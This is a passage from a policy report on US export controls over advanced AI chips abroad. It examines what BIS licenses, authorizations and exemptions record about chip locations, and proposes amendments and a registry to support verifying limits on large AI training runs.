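BIS has an export control officer in the United Arab Emirates and works with local authorities to prevent illegal re-exports. An officer already in the country could visit a data center at much lower cost than a team from Washington. But the officer also has to monitor a major shipping hub that handles many other controlled goods. The July rule also doesn't require approved companies to sign an agreement to admit inspectors, whereas every VEU applicant must sign one.

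The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS issues a further notice. BIS wrote in the preamble that the two companies would have to apply for approval if they had not "become U.S. companies" by then. The note in the regulation makes no exception for companies that have done so, so BIS would probably have to publish a notice either way.

G42's approval has an expiry date, so before renewing it, BIS could ask G42 for the address of every data center and a count of the chips in each. The rule does not require BIS to ask. If the approval lapsed, G42 would need a license for new chips but would keep the ones it already had. BIS will not have the same opportunity with the government agencies and the eight US companies, whose approvals have no expiry date, or with validated end-users, whose approvals continue until BIS revokes them.

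### Data centers with Chinese customers

The November 2026 rule is mainly about who uses chips. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS held in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. A Chinese company could therefore go to another country to rent chips that it could not have bought for use at home.

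The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already restricted purchases by Chinese companies' foreign branches, a requirement that its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates to November 2023. That control depended on where the buyer had its headquarters, and did not stop a Chinese company from renting chips owned by someone else. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the new rule as a way to stop companies from using remote access to get around controls on physical shipments. BIS's announcement credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

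Section 744.24 of the EAR requires a supplier to get a license if it knows that AI chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

A data center could provide a Chinese customer with up to 757 H100s without crossing the threshold. Running at a third of their peak rate, those chips would reach 10^24 operations in about 46 days. A customer could therefore break the limit in the proposed treaty at a data center that had no reason to apply to BIS for a license.

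It also matters whether BIS counts Chinese customers separately or together. In its preamble, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in another. If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rented 100 H100s, they would exceed the threshold only if BIS added up their computing power, which would total 15.8 million TPP.

#### Licenses for chips already installed

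Section 744.24 still applies after chips are delivered, which is its most relevant feature for finding them. A data center may have no Chinese customers when its chips arrive but take on a large one two years later. Morrison Foerster explains that the control covers such a change of use even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the data center's owner or operator, must then get a license.

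Data centers that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". If BIS requires the usual address and quantity, these applications will describe chips that are already in a building, including some that arrived when no license was required. From the other routes, BIS mostly learns where a supplier plans to send chips.

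The number of data centers that will apply is uncertain. An operator can avoid the requirement by dropping a Chinese customer or reducing the computing power it provides, and BIS might then never learn about the site. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest, because the threshold applies to linked data centers combined.

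Some operators may also be afraid to apply for a license because the application could give BIS evidence of a past violation. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS's rule includes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier arrangements with Chinese customers. A promise not to punish companies that come forward could bring in more applications, but it would also reward companies that had broken the rules.

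#### Customer checks and recommender systems

BIS requires data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including whether people in embargoed countries own them directly or indirectly. These checks should leave useful records in company files. But BIS does not mention a general duty to send it the results, so it may see them only in an investigation or a license application.

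A data center VEU must list all its current customers in each report, apart from any exceptions in the terms of its authorization. This duty is broader than reporting only Chinese customers, so BIS would also learn about a large American or French developer. If a limit on AI training applied to everyone, a record of only Chinese customers would leave out most of the leading developers.

BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which online stores and social media companies use to choose what people see. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), the exception applies only to computing used exclusively for that purpose, and only if reporting requirements are met. The contents of those reports are unconfirmed. The same chip can rank videos at one time and train a language model at another, so BIS would need records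 of what the chips ran to verify a customer's claim of exclusive use.

### Shipments to Southeast Asia and Brazil

Since 19 November, AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil have also needed a license. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and the Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. BIS will review applications case by case, so it should receive an address and a quantity for each order from, for example, a Malaysian cloud company.

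The license requirement does not apply to chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, "provided certain reporting requirements are met". Morrison Foerster adds that the supplier of the chips (the exporter, reexporter or transferor) must do the reporting. The required contents and frequency of the reports are unconfirmed. The reports could be the most useful new source of data on chips abroad, because large US cloud companies are among the most likely buyers in these countries and no longer have to file a license application if the supplier reports.

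The reexporter's twice-yearly report under the data center authorization is a reasonable model. If suppliers to the five countries had to provide the same details, BIS could add up deliveries to Microsoft in Malaysia from every foreign factory, including deliveries that US customs filings miss. The report would be more useful if it also named the data center, because the recipient's address might be an office in Kuala Lumpur.

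Even a very detailed supplier's report would say little about what happened later. Suppose a US cloud company receives 50 racks at a data center in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and then:

- moves ten racks to its own data center in Kuala Lumpur;
- sells ten to another US company in Johor;
- ships ten to its own data center in Jakarta, Indonesia; and
- scraps five.

The first move probably would not require a report, because it does not change the end user or the end use and so would not be an in-country transfer. The sale would be an in-country transfer, and the shipment to Jakarta would be a reexport. The cloud company would be the supplier in both and would have to report them to avoid needing a license. The five scrapped racks might not appear anywhere, especially if the company kept them in a storeroom. Of the 35 racks that left the original data center, BIS could learn about the 20 that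 the company sold or shipped to Jakarta, but only if the rules for these reports cover every such transaction.

Records of those 20 racks would still be better than what the data center authorization provides, because its inventory does not list removals separately. But a data center VEU would have to report a new total in January or July, while BIS gets no later count from a supplier's report to compare with the deliveries.

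Malaysia has its own record of chips leaving the country. EconoTimes reports that in July 2025 it introduced permits for high-performance US AI chips leaving or passing through its territory. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry was checking whether chips imported by a company called Speedmatrix had later left lawfully. Smugglers won't apply for permits, but investigators can still use the permit records. If chips are missing from a data center and no permit covers them, they are either elsewhere in Malaysia or left the country illegally.

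Singapore is looking for ways to give legitimate companies there trusted access to advanced chips. A data center authorization is an obvious option, if BIS still offers one, and would give the US government a regular inventory of the chips. BIS could instead create another list like the one for the United Arab Emirates, which would give companies much the same access but provide BIS with much less information.

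### What each route records

Individual licenses give BIS a better initial figure, but the data center authorization is better for finding out which chips an operator still has a year later. In the table, "unknown" means the terms are unpublished or unconfirmed.

| Route | Site address | Chip count | Later inventory | Customers | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center VEU (October 2024 text) | Yes, before delivery | From supplier records; not in the application | Twice a year, with no set unit | Yes | Agreed in advance |
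| G42 and Humain licenses | Normally in the application | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s each | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| UAE approved list | Not required; "[RESERVED]" for G42 and Core42 | Customs filings for direct US shipments only | Not required by the rule | Not required by the rule | No advance agreement; BIS has an officer in the country |
| License under section 744.24 | Normally in the application | Normally in the application | Unknown | Chinese customers above the threshold | Unknown |
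| License for the five countries | In the application | In the application | Depends on license conditions | Depends on license conditions | Depends on license conditions |
| US-headquartered recipients in the five countries | Unknown, except in customs filings | Unknown, except in customs filings | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

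## What it would take to build a registry of chips installed abroad

A registry of installed compute is a maintained record of which AI chips are at each site, who holds them and what state they are in. The data center authorization produces part of such a record for the operators that join. BIS could fix most of the faults in those operators' reports with a few paragraphs of new regulation, but getting reports from everyone else would be much harder.

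### Published proposals

Later proposals often build on two papers. Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a way to verify limits on large training runs that relied partly on tracking chips, so that nobody could build up an unrecorded stock. Girish Sastry and colleagues (2024) made the general case for governing AI through computing power and suggested a chip registry, among other measures.

Newer proposals differ mostly in where they would begin. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would start with allied countries. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a registry, and each advanced chip could carry a unique digital or physical ID. Random audits would come next, followed by monitoring features built into the chips. Countries that stayed out would have restricted access to the most advanced chips, which would give governments a reason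 to join.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering every high-performance chip at the factory. A central database would log each chip's serial number, past owners, declared use and every transfer. Certified outside auditors would visit large data centers, and countries with few regulators might get money or technical help. The paper acknowledges that chips are hard to track because they are portable and companies produce millions of them a year.

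*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues for tracking chips instead of hunting for secret data centers. Few companies make advanced chips, so the supply chain is easy to watch, whereas a hidden data center may be hard to detect. Developers may also learn to train one model across many sites, which would make any single building less important. An inspector would establish where each chip was at one point, and cameras or on-chip mechanisms would then show whether it had left.

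The data center authorization works the other way round. BIS approves sites, and a chip enters the operator's reports only if it reaches one of them. With a list from the factories, investigators could calculate how many chips they still had to find:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips registered − chips destroyed

If factories had made a million chips, and the registry showed 930,000 in use or storage and 20,000 destroyed, 50,000 would be missing. BIS can't do this calculation with reports from approved operators alone, because those reports don't include the total number of chips made.

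### What each entry needs

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues specifies a register in the most detail. Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of every group of chips above the 16-H100 limit, and would update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and interconnects, plus serial numbers where available.

The treaty counts chips in H100-equivalents, each defined as a TPP of 15,824 (slightly below the 15,832 calculated earlier, because of rounding). It also limits the total memory of an unmonitored group of chips to 1,280 gigabytes, as much as 16 H100s have, to make it harder to spread an illegal training run over many small groups. The two limits can allow different numbers of the same chip. The AI processor in Nvidia's GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so an owner could keep six of them under the speed limit but only four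 under the memory limit. A registry should therefore record the model and number of chips, so that analysts can calculate whatever unit they need.

Reading the serial number on every chip would mean opening servers, so it would be less work for operators to scan the label on each server and for manufacturers to supply a list of the chips inside. Operators would then have to report any chip they replaced, or the lists would gradually become inaccurate.

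Each entry also needs to name the building and the chips' owner and operator. In a shared data center, the landlord, the chips' owner and the operator could be three different companies, and an inspector would need to know which of them could grant access.

A chip's status matters because someone could sell a chip and report it as scrapped. Scher and colleagues would treat broken and surplus chips as working ones until officials had certified their destruction. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval, and inspectors could watch the move.

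| Requirement | October 2024 duties | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of count | "Items", with no set unit | Chips by model |
| Identifier | None | Server serial numbers |
| Exact site | Approved addresses, but no count at each | A count at each address |
| Holder | The approved operator | The owner as well |
| Status | None | Running, switched off, stored or awaiting disposal |
| Moves | No separate entry | Notice 14 days ahead |
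| Independent checks | Consent to inspections, with no schedule | A minimum frequency and a free choice of rooms |

### Draft amendments

The smallest set of changes would leave most of section 748.15 alone. Taking the text of BIS's October 2024 rule as the starting point, BIS could make six edits:

1. In paragraph (f)(1)(ii)(A), replace the inventory of "eligible items received" with: "For each authorized location, the number of advanced chips present on the last day of the reporting period, by manufacturer and model, however the end user obtained them, and the serial number of each server that contains them."
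2. In (f)(1)(ii)(B), replace the dates of receipt with: "Each arrival, transfer between locations, sale, loss and disposal since the last report, with its date, quantity and serial numbers."
3. Add (f)(1)(ii)(E): "The owner of the chips at each location, and how many are running, switched off, stored or awaiting disposal."
4. Add a new paragraph: "Except in an emergency, the end user must notify BIS 14 days before it moves chips with a combined TPP above 250,000 out of a building."
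5. In (f)(2), add: "BIS will inspect each authorized location at least once every five years. Its officials may choose which rooms and servers to check."
6. In (h), add: "The end user must continue to report for as long as it holds chips received under this authorization, including after suspension or revocation."

BIS should also say that "as appropriate" doesn't apply to the first three edits. Otherwise an operator could still argue that it is allowed to leave parts out.

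The phrase "however the end user obtained them" would help the most. The operator with 93 racks in the earlier example could honestly have reported any of four totals, depending on how it read the rule. Under the new wording, it would have to report 61 racks at site A and 32 at site B. With the second edit, its report would also explain the change since the previous one.

The fourth edit sets the threshold at about 16 H100s, to match the treaty. A lower threshold would trigger a notice whenever a technician sent a faulty server for repair.

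The sixth edit departs furthest from the existing text, which frees an operator from an item's conditions once the item no longer needs a license. But the October 2024 rule already keeps records of earlier shipments open to review after that happens. Extending this principle to inventories would be a modest legal change, but it would be harder to enforce, because an operator that no longer needs BIS's approval for anything has less to lose by ignoring the requirement.

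The edits do not change the customer list or the description of how the operator uses its compute. Both are useful for other purposes, but a registry of locations does not need them.

BIS could make these changes quickly. It wrote in October 2024 that export control law exempts such rules from advance notice and public comment. The Paperwork Reduction Act is a bigger obstacle, since nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid control number from the White House budget office. BIS created the authorization under its existing number for license applications, but it would probably need a new approval to collect inventories with thousands of serial numbers.

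### How much of the foreign stock a registry would cover

Better forms would not bring in more operators. The share of foreign chips that the authorization covers is a product of three shares:

coverage = A × B × C

- A is the share of chips abroad that are in countries where an operator can use the authorization.
- B is the share of those chips held by approved operators.
- C is the share of the approved operators' chips that they must report.

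If BIS has approved nobody, B and coverage are both zero. The values below are assumptions chosen to show how the formula behaves. Estimating A from real data would require sorting a dataset of chips and data centers, such as those the research group Epoch AI publishes, by country and license requirement.

| Case | A | B | C | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15% | 5% | 50% | 0.4% |
| High | 40% | 50% | 95% | 19% |
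| Low, with the draft amendments | 15% | 5% | 100% | 0.75% |
| High, with the draft amendments | 40% | 50% | 100% | 20% |
| Low, if every holder in these countries reports | 15% | 100% | 100% | 15% |
| High, if every holder in these countries reports | 40% | 100% | 100% | 40% |

A can't be very high, because the October 2024 text excludes China and shipments to most close US partners don't need a license. The five countries that BIS added in November 2026 raise it. The low value assumes that most foreign chips are in China, Europe, Japan and similar places, and the high value assumes a lot of construction in the Gulf and Southeast Asia.

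Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licenses but don't belong in A. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), that requirement comes from Part 744 of the EAR, which the data center authorization doesn't override. A Chinese company's data center in Germany would therefore gain nothing from applying for the authorization.

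B is low in the first case because many of the largest buyers can use the license exemptions for the United Arab Emirates, Southeast Asia and Brazil instead. For B to reach 50 percent, BIS would probably have to add inventory requirements to those exemptions or withdraw them.

The share of chips received under the authorization varies by operator. A new data center might have received nearly all of its chips that way, while an older one might have bought half under ordinary licenses.

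The draft amendments would add at most one percentage point to coverage in both the low and high cases. Extending the reporting duty to every holder in the same countries would raise coverage from 0.4 to 15 percent in the low case and from 19 to 40 percent in the high case. To build a registry, BIS should first settle on a good reporting form and then require it on every route, including the licenses and exemptions that have replaced the authorization.

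Even then, the registry would be missing more than half of the AI chips installed abroad. Those chips are in China or in countries where BIS requires no license.

### Authority where no license is required

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction, which do not include simply owning a chip. Its authority is therefore clearest when a chip is about to move and weakest over, for example, a company in Frankfurt that bought its chips legally two years ago and isn't moving them. The October 2024 rule also cites a power to take "any other action necessary" to carry out the act. BIS might argue that this lets it require inventories from existing owners, but a foreign company with no US business could ignore the request.

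BIS's practical leverage comes from its ability to restrict future chip orders. In November, BIS used the threat of future restrictions to press data centers with large Chinese customers to get licenses. It could use the same threat to back a request for an inventory, which would work best on companies that plan to keep growing.

BIS can also impose a license requirement and then waive it for companies that report, as it did in November for US-headquartered companies in the five new countries. The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement would have allowed a similar arrangement almost everywhere. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS dropped that rule amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. A second attempt at a worldwide requirement would meet the same opposition, even if its only purpose were to collect reports.

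A more modest option is to require reports from suppliers but not from buyers. Part 743 of the EAR already requires exporters to report some shipments that don't need an individual license. BIS amended Part 743 in November, so the requirement for the new reports on US-headquartered companies may be in that part. BIS could ask every supplier of AI chips for the delivery address, model, quantity and serial numbers, whatever the destination. Customs filings would corroborate the reports on direct shipments from the United States.

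Supplier reports would give BIS a record of deliveries but no later count of the chips. The host government is in a much better position to make that count. Scher and colleagues point out that a state can legally require everyone in its territory to report chips, examine distributors' sales records, interview the technicians who build data centers, and send the police if it suspects concealment. A workable registry in allied countries would probably combine supplier reports to BIS with inventories collected by the host government, and the two governments would compare totals.

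Congress could give BIS broader powers, but the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would not require an inventory of every chip abroad.

### Reasons for operators to join

The data center authorization is attractive to operators only when their alternatives are worse. The approved list for the United Arab Emirates is one alternative, and it is open to the operators whose data would be most useful for a registry.

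BIS could require the same inventory from everyone who receives AI chips without a license, so that operators would have no reason to choose a route for its lighter paperwork. It could start with G42, whose approval comes up for renewal in April 2027.

BIS could also offer more to operators that report well. It might decide on their new sites within a fixed number of days, or accept their audited inventories as proof of compliance with the Chip Security Act, if that becomes law. Given how often the rules have changed since 2024, operators might value a promise that their approval would survive a rule change more than either of these, but no administration can guarantee that the next one would keep it.

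Operators with unexplained gaps in their records have the most to lose from an honest first count. BIS could offer a one-time window in which companies could declare all their chips without being penalized for past reporting errors, while still penalizing sales to prohibited buyers. BIS would give up some enforcement cases about paperwork but get a much more accurate starting figure.

### Chips delivered before the registry

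A registry that begins in 2027 will not automatically include chips delivered before then. The first draft amendment would cover older chips at approved sites. Older chips elsewhere would stay unrecorded until their owners requested something from BIS or the host government began counting them.

Chips that predate the registry would make up a shrinking share of the computing power installed abroad as new chips were added. If the total doubled every year, their share would fall to half after one year and an eighth after three. A registry that left them out might be good enough for a government that wants to know who the largest AI developers are.

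Under a fixed limit on training, unrecorded chips still matter as they age, because an old chip performs as many operations as before. A thousand unrecorded H100s would probably train a better model in 2030 than in 2025, since developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computation.

Older chips are easier to find when many are in one place. Scher and colleagues think data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their buildings and power use, and that intelligence services can probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Paperwork is therefore most useful for sites with a few hundred to a few thousand chips, which exceed the treaty's limit but could be missed by a satellite analyst. BIS should start with supplier records for orders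 of that size, since some of those records are still in company archives.

### Filings and inspections at different scales

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) is planning a survey of similar size. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the EIA proposed on 27 November to collect annual energy data from US data centers with at least 1 megawatt of capacity for computing equipment. It expects 1,400 respondents to spend 12,200 hours in total, or about 8.7 hours each. At the EIA's rate of $94.94 an hour, that costs about $1.16 million a year.

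The table below uses the same time and hourly rate for a registry with two reports per site each year. Its figures are based on the assumptions that two inspectors spend five working days on each visit, including travel and write-up, and that an inspector works 200 days a year.

| | 10 sites | 100 sites | 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a year | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Operators' time | 174 hours | 1,740 hours | 17,400 hours |
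| Cost to operators | $16,500 | $165,000 | $1.65 million |
| Visits a year, if each site gets one | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Full-time inspectors needed | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Visits a year to a random fifth of sites | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Full-time inspectors needed | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

Operators could manage the reporting at every scale. Even reporting on 1,000 sites would take them less than one and a half times as long as the EIA's survey. The 8.7-hour estimate could be too low for an operator's first inventory, when staff have to match serial numbers to servers, and too high for later reports, when software can produce most of the report. If BIS adopted the treaty's 90-day updates, the hours would roughly double.

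Inspections are the harder part. BIS completed a little over 130 end-use checks in China in a year, so annual visits to 1,000 data centers would take almost eight times as many. Visiting a random sample would take far fewer inspections but expose false reports more slowly. If BIS visited a random fifth of the sites each year, chosen afresh each time, a given site would have a 49 percent chance of at least one visit in three years (1 − 0.8^3). BIS could improve on this by sending inspectors first to sites where the supplier and operator figures disagree.

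Inspections on this scale have precedents. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union's successor states carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years of the START I arms treaty. Those programs were backed by treaties and had dedicated inspectors, while BIS's officers also have to check machine tools, aircraft parts and everything else on the control list.

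The EIA's survey is less useful as a model for what to collect. Sites smaller than one megawatt, which could power up to about 1,400 H100s, would not have to fill in the form. A site just below that size, running at a third of its peak rate, could reach 10^24 operations in less than four weeks. The treaty's limit of 16 H100s corresponds to only about 11 kilowatts. The survey also covers only the United States, and the EIA has not yet said whether answering will be mandatory. The EIA would publish only totals, and the law restricts the data to statistical use, so BIS couldn't use an individual answer to find a missing rack.

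### Objections

Based on the EIA's figures, two reports a year would cost a site about $1,650, which is small compared with the price of a thousand H100s, around $30 million in 2025. Operators would have more reason to object to the application, which includes a security plan and a customer list, than to the inventory. A registry doesn't need most of that information, so BIS could offer a shorter application to operators that only want to register their chips.

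A registry would need to protect trade secrets, because a competitor that knew how many chips a cloud company had, and when more were arriving, could estimate its prices and guess at its next model. BIS already keeps quantities off the public VEU list, and it could publish only national totals from a registry, as the EIA plans to do. A country with a single large operator would need different treatment, because the national total would reveal that operator's holdings. A leak would also do less harm if the registry left out customers and workloads.

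Foreign governments may object to a US agency keeping a list of equipment on their soil, much as China objected to inspections under the General VEU. A host government could instead run its own registry and share the results. It would accept this more easily, but the United States would have to trust its count. An international body could also send inspectors. Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan, which is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits international nuclear inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the inspecting agency.

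The objection would also be weaker if the United States disclosed its own chips on the same terms. Under the authorization, foreign operators report to the US government and receive no reports in return. No rival power would accept that arrangement as the basis for a limit on training.

The most serious objection to a registry is that thieves could use it to find warehouses full of chips, and an enemy could use it to plan sabotage or an airstrike. Host governments have reason to worry, since Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that chips gathered in known places are easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement.

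A registry adds little to this danger for the largest sites, because their locations are usually public already. Smaller sites would lose some protection. BIS could reduce the risk by keeping addresses and chip counts in separate systems and giving few people access to both. Alternatively, an operator could keep its detailed list and send BIS a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the list that changes if anyone alters an entry. An inspector on site could then check that the list still produced the same code. BIS would have a total for the country and a way to detect changes to the operator's records, but not the sites' locations. The drawback is that nobody could find the sites quickly in an emergency, which is one of the main reasons to have a registry.

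The United States and the Soviet Union faced a worse version of this dilemma with their strategic nuclear weapons. Under START I, they agreed to exchange the weapons' coordinates and site diagrams, and kept the exchange classified. Each decided that knowing where the other's weapons were was worth revealing its own. Data centers are far less sensitive than missile silos, but a government would reveal where its data centers are only if it got something comparable in return.

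### What a halt on training would need

If governments agreed to halt large training runs, officials would first need a list of the biggest sites and a contact at each. Scher and colleagues suggest that a halt could proceed in stages, with countries declaring and centralizing data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. They also want inspectors to be able to reach any large group of chips within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

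The October 2024 duties would give BIS addresses and a contact person for approved sites on the first day. BIS could not reliably tell which site to visit first, because the duties don't require a chip count for each site. Under the draft amendments, BIS could rank the sites by number of chips and would have been notified of large moves.

Network connections would affect the order too. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, so officials should treat linked sites as one. To do that, they would need the interconnect entry from the treaty's register, which the draft amendments leave out. BIS asks about networks in the application and could have operators update the answer with each report.

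How accurate the registry must be depends on the limit. An H100 at a third of its peak rate performs about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second, so the number of H100s needed to reach 10^24 operations in a year is:

10^24 ÷ (3.3 × 10^14 × 31.5 million seconds) ≈ 96

A registry that missed 10,000 of a million chips would be 99 percent complete, which is better than anything BIS has now. But the missing chips could still be used for about 104 training runs of that size in a year, or a single run of about 10^26 operations. In the earlier example, an operator could honestly report totals that differ by 792 chips. That many chips could be used for eight banned runs a year if they were only as fast as H100s.

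A registry with realistic errors could support a halt to the largest training runs much sooner than it could support a ban with a threshold of 10^24 operations. Governments could begin with a high threshold and lower it as inspectors found more of the missing chips. But better algorithms may make smaller runs dangerous before the threshold comes down.

A halt would also require evidence of what the chips are doing, which an inventory doesn't contain. An inspector could check the electricity meter if every chip at a site had to be off, but operators who were allowed to keep running existing models would have to show that they weren't training new ones. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which an operator logs a data center's work, lets inspectors verify the log, and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

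A run of 10^24 operations takes about 842,000 H100-hours at a third of the peak rate. A site with 1,000 H100s has 8.76 million chip-hours a year, so it would have to account for more than 90 percent of them to show that it had not done such a run that year. A site with 10,000 would have to account for more than 99 percent. The chip count in this calculation comes from the registry, and an operator that hid a tenth of its chips from the registry could still present a perfect log for the rest.

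Scher and Thiergart say one way to check a log is to re-run part of the declared workload, an idea they trace partly to Shavit. The re-run requires a data center that all sides trust with the code and data, which they say would be hard to arrange. Remote checks built into chips could eventually replace some visits, but Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop. A halt that began before then would depend on people with access to the buildings.

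Operators give BIS their inventories for US export control, but a halt led by the United States and China would require sharing at least some of that data with Chinese officials or an international body. BIS could prepare now by adding a clause to its approval letters in which the operator agrees that BIS may give the location, model and number of its chips to the inspectors of a future agreement. Negotiating that consent with each operator after a halt had begun would take up days when inspectors should already be traveling.
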